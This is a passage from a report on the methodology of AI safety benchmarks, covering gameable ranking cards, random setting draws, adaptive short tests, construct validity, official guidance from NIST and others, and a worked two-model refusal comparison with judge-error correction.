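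The card's weakness is that the evaluator chooses the range. To show that its model is more truthful than Yi, Mistral's developer could declare a range of only the 12 probability settings, which all rank Mistral first and Yi last. The card would then report perfect agreement, although Yi has the highest average over all 48 settings. Only a reader who looked closely at the settings would notice that the range left out free text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could game the card in this way, and say that a version for regulators would need an authority other than the developer to govern it. They don't name a body to adopt or enforce their proposal.

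More disclosure can also make selective quotation easier. A developer with 48 published rankings can advertise the most flattering one and truthfully add that the full results are online. To make this harder, an independent body could publish a list of acceptable settings, draw ten at random after the developer has submitted its model, and report how many of the ten each model wins. If the other model ranks higher in 12 of the 48 settings, a random draw of ten would miss all 12 only about 4% of the time.

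Drawing ten settings would also take far fewer runs than testing all of them. Covering the 48 settings took 144 runs for each model on each benchmark, because 24 of the settings involve randomness and needed five runs each. With 295 items, that comes to about 42,500 results per model, compared with 2,950 for ten settings run once each.

Evaluators could reduce testing further by leaving out settings that rarely change the models' ranking. Numerical precision may be one of them, since the three models kept the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons between compressed and higher-precision versions.

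### Short tests

Evaluators can also reduce the cost by using fewer items. Spagliardi and colleagues used item response theory to choose the items that reveal most about a model. In the two-parameter model, the information an item provides is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 that the model passes half the time provides 0.56 units of information. This falls to 0.11 if the model passes 95% of the time, and to 0.06 if the model passes half the time but the discrimination is only 0.5. An adaptive test gives the model the most informative item, uses the answer to update its estimate of the model's trait, and repeats.

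The researchers fitted the item parameters on all but ten of the models, then tested those ten. They measured agreement as the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on the short test and on the full benchmark, averaged over at least 70 random choices of the ten models. The table shows the shortest adaptive test they tried that reached a correlation of 0.90 for each benchmark except SafetyBench, where none did.

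| Benchmark | All items | Items in the adaptive test | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

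On AIR-Bench, a collection of prompts in 314 risk categories, six chosen items work nearly as well as all 5,694. But on HarmBench, 17 random items work as well as 17 chosen ones, and on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random items work better. So an evaluator should compare any short test with a random one of the same length before doing the extra analysis.

A correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence that closely ranked models are in the right order. If each neighbouring pair in a ranking of ten models were swapped (first with second, third with fourth and so on), the Spearman correlation would still be 0.94. A short test can separate strong models from weak ones and still put every near tie in the wrong order. Adaptive tests also give different items to different models, so comparisons between models lose the precision gained from shared items. A fixed short test avoids this, and the best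 of the fixed selections also came close to the full ranking on most of the benchmarks.

Short tests are most useful for screening. An evaluator could use a fixed short test to compare many models in several languages or harnesses, then run the full benchmark on pairs with close scores. But the item parameters may change with the harness, so items that are informative under one harness may be less informative under another.

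### Separate scores and what they measure

A reader also needs to know what each score covers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) specify which risks they cover. Most (143, or 68%) test the model's answer to a single message. A ranking from such a test doesn't show which model gives in after ten messages of pressure.

The review also found that 186 benchmarks (89%) use a fixed set of data. Every model then answers the same items, but scores can still vary with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and the version of the judge. Yu and colleagues warn that readers can't easily tell an improvement from noise unless evaluators document these details. Nearly all the benchmarks (198) include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer. The review recommends recording the date of access, the exact model weights where available, the system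 prompt, the judge's version and the scoring rules word for word.

Construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is supposed to, needs its own evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define the construct before running a test, justify their choice of tasks, and measure the construct's components separately. For a refusal benchmark, evaluators would report separate scores for fraud, privacy and copyright, with evidence that the items in each group behave alike. Stewart and colleagues did this kind of test when they compared one trait with three.

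Separate scores let readers choose their own weights. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku. The model refused 80.6% of requests about violence or extremism, which make up 0.79% of real conversations in their data, so the calibrated frequency should be 0.15%. It refused 84.8% of sexual requests, which make up 5.93%, so the calibrated frequency should be 0.90%. The paper instead reports 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, which reverses their order. The figure for violence can't be right, because it is higher than the share of requests about violence. Readers can catch the mistake because the paper also publishes the refusal rates and the shares.

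### Testing standards and official guidance

Human testing has long had professional rules on such matters. Three American associations publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. According to *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025), the 2014 edition describes fairness in several ways, including equal treatment during testing, the absence of measurement bias, and valid interpretation of individual scores. ETS, a testing organisation, quotes the *Standards* as stating that "fairness is a fundamental validity issue", and defines fairness as the extent to which conclusions drawn from scores are valid for diverse groups.

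Applied to a leaderboard, that definition would require a score of 90% to support the same conclusion about a model whichever developer built it. Evaluators would need evidence of this before comparing developers, and reporting that every model answered the same questions wouldn't be enough. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), which covers an earlier edition, also calls information about measurement error essential to the proper use of a test, so by that standard evaluators would need to report error estimates with their rankings.

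Official guidance for AI benchmarks is newer and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST invited comments on the draft, describes its three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In a companion document on uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions, much as Chouldechova and colleagues do, and applies its statistical method to 22 leading models on three capability benchmarks.

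In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. This check would reveal a grader that errs more often on one model than on another only if evaluators calculated its error rate separately for each model.

The guidance also has a large gap for safety rankings, because it excludes refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow all of it and still have no rule for deciding whether a higher refusal score makes one model safer than another.

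Other official work addresses parts of the problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out principles that cover more than automated tests. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers draft templates for NIST. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments in November on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

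The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models but did not release it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Readers therefore can't check a ranking against that framework.

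### A minimal report on two models

Suppose a laboratory compares models A and B on 600 harmful requests, 400 about fraud and 200 about privacy. People label both models' answers to every request under one main setting. A language-model judge labels the same answers, so the laboratory can calculate the judge's error rates for each model. The judge then scores both models under ten more settings drawn at random from a published list.

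Before testing, the laboratory announces that it will rank one model above the other only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero and the same model leads under all ten extra settings.

| | Fraud (400 requests) | Privacy (200 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, according to people | A 88%, B 81% | A 74%, B 77% |
| Only A refused | 52 | 15 |
| Only B refused | 24 | 21 |
| Difference, A minus B (95% interval) | +7.0 points (2.8 to 11.2) | −3.0 points (−8.9 to 2.9) |
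| Safe answers that the judge flagged | A 7 of 352, B 26 of 324 | A 3 of 148, B 3 of 154 |
| Harmful answers that the judge missed | A 10 of 48, B 15 of 76 | A 10 of 52, B 9 of 46 |
| Extra settings in which A led, after correcting for the judge | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Verdict | A above B | Order not established |

The intervals come from the requests on which the models differed. If only A refused b of the n requests and only B refused c, the standard error of the difference is:

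√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For fraud, this is √(52 + 24 − 28² / 400) / 400, or 2.15 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 times that amount on either side of 7.0.

The judge's errors would have exaggerated A's lead on fraud. The judge flagged 2% of A's safe answers and 8% of B's, so its uncorrected verdicts put the models 10.5 points apart instead of 7. The laboratory therefore corrects each model's score separately in the ten extra settings. This assumes the judge's error rates stay about the same across settings, which the laboratory could check by having people label a few dozen answers from each setting.

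A conventional leaderboard would publish one average per model over the 600 requests, 83.3% for A and 79.7% for B. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.2 to 7.1 points, also excludes zero. But A's lead depends on how much weight fraud gets. Two thirds of the requests are about fraud, and on these scores B would lead if fraud counted for less than 30% of the total. Unless the laboratory can justify its weights, it should report "order not established" for refusal as a whole.
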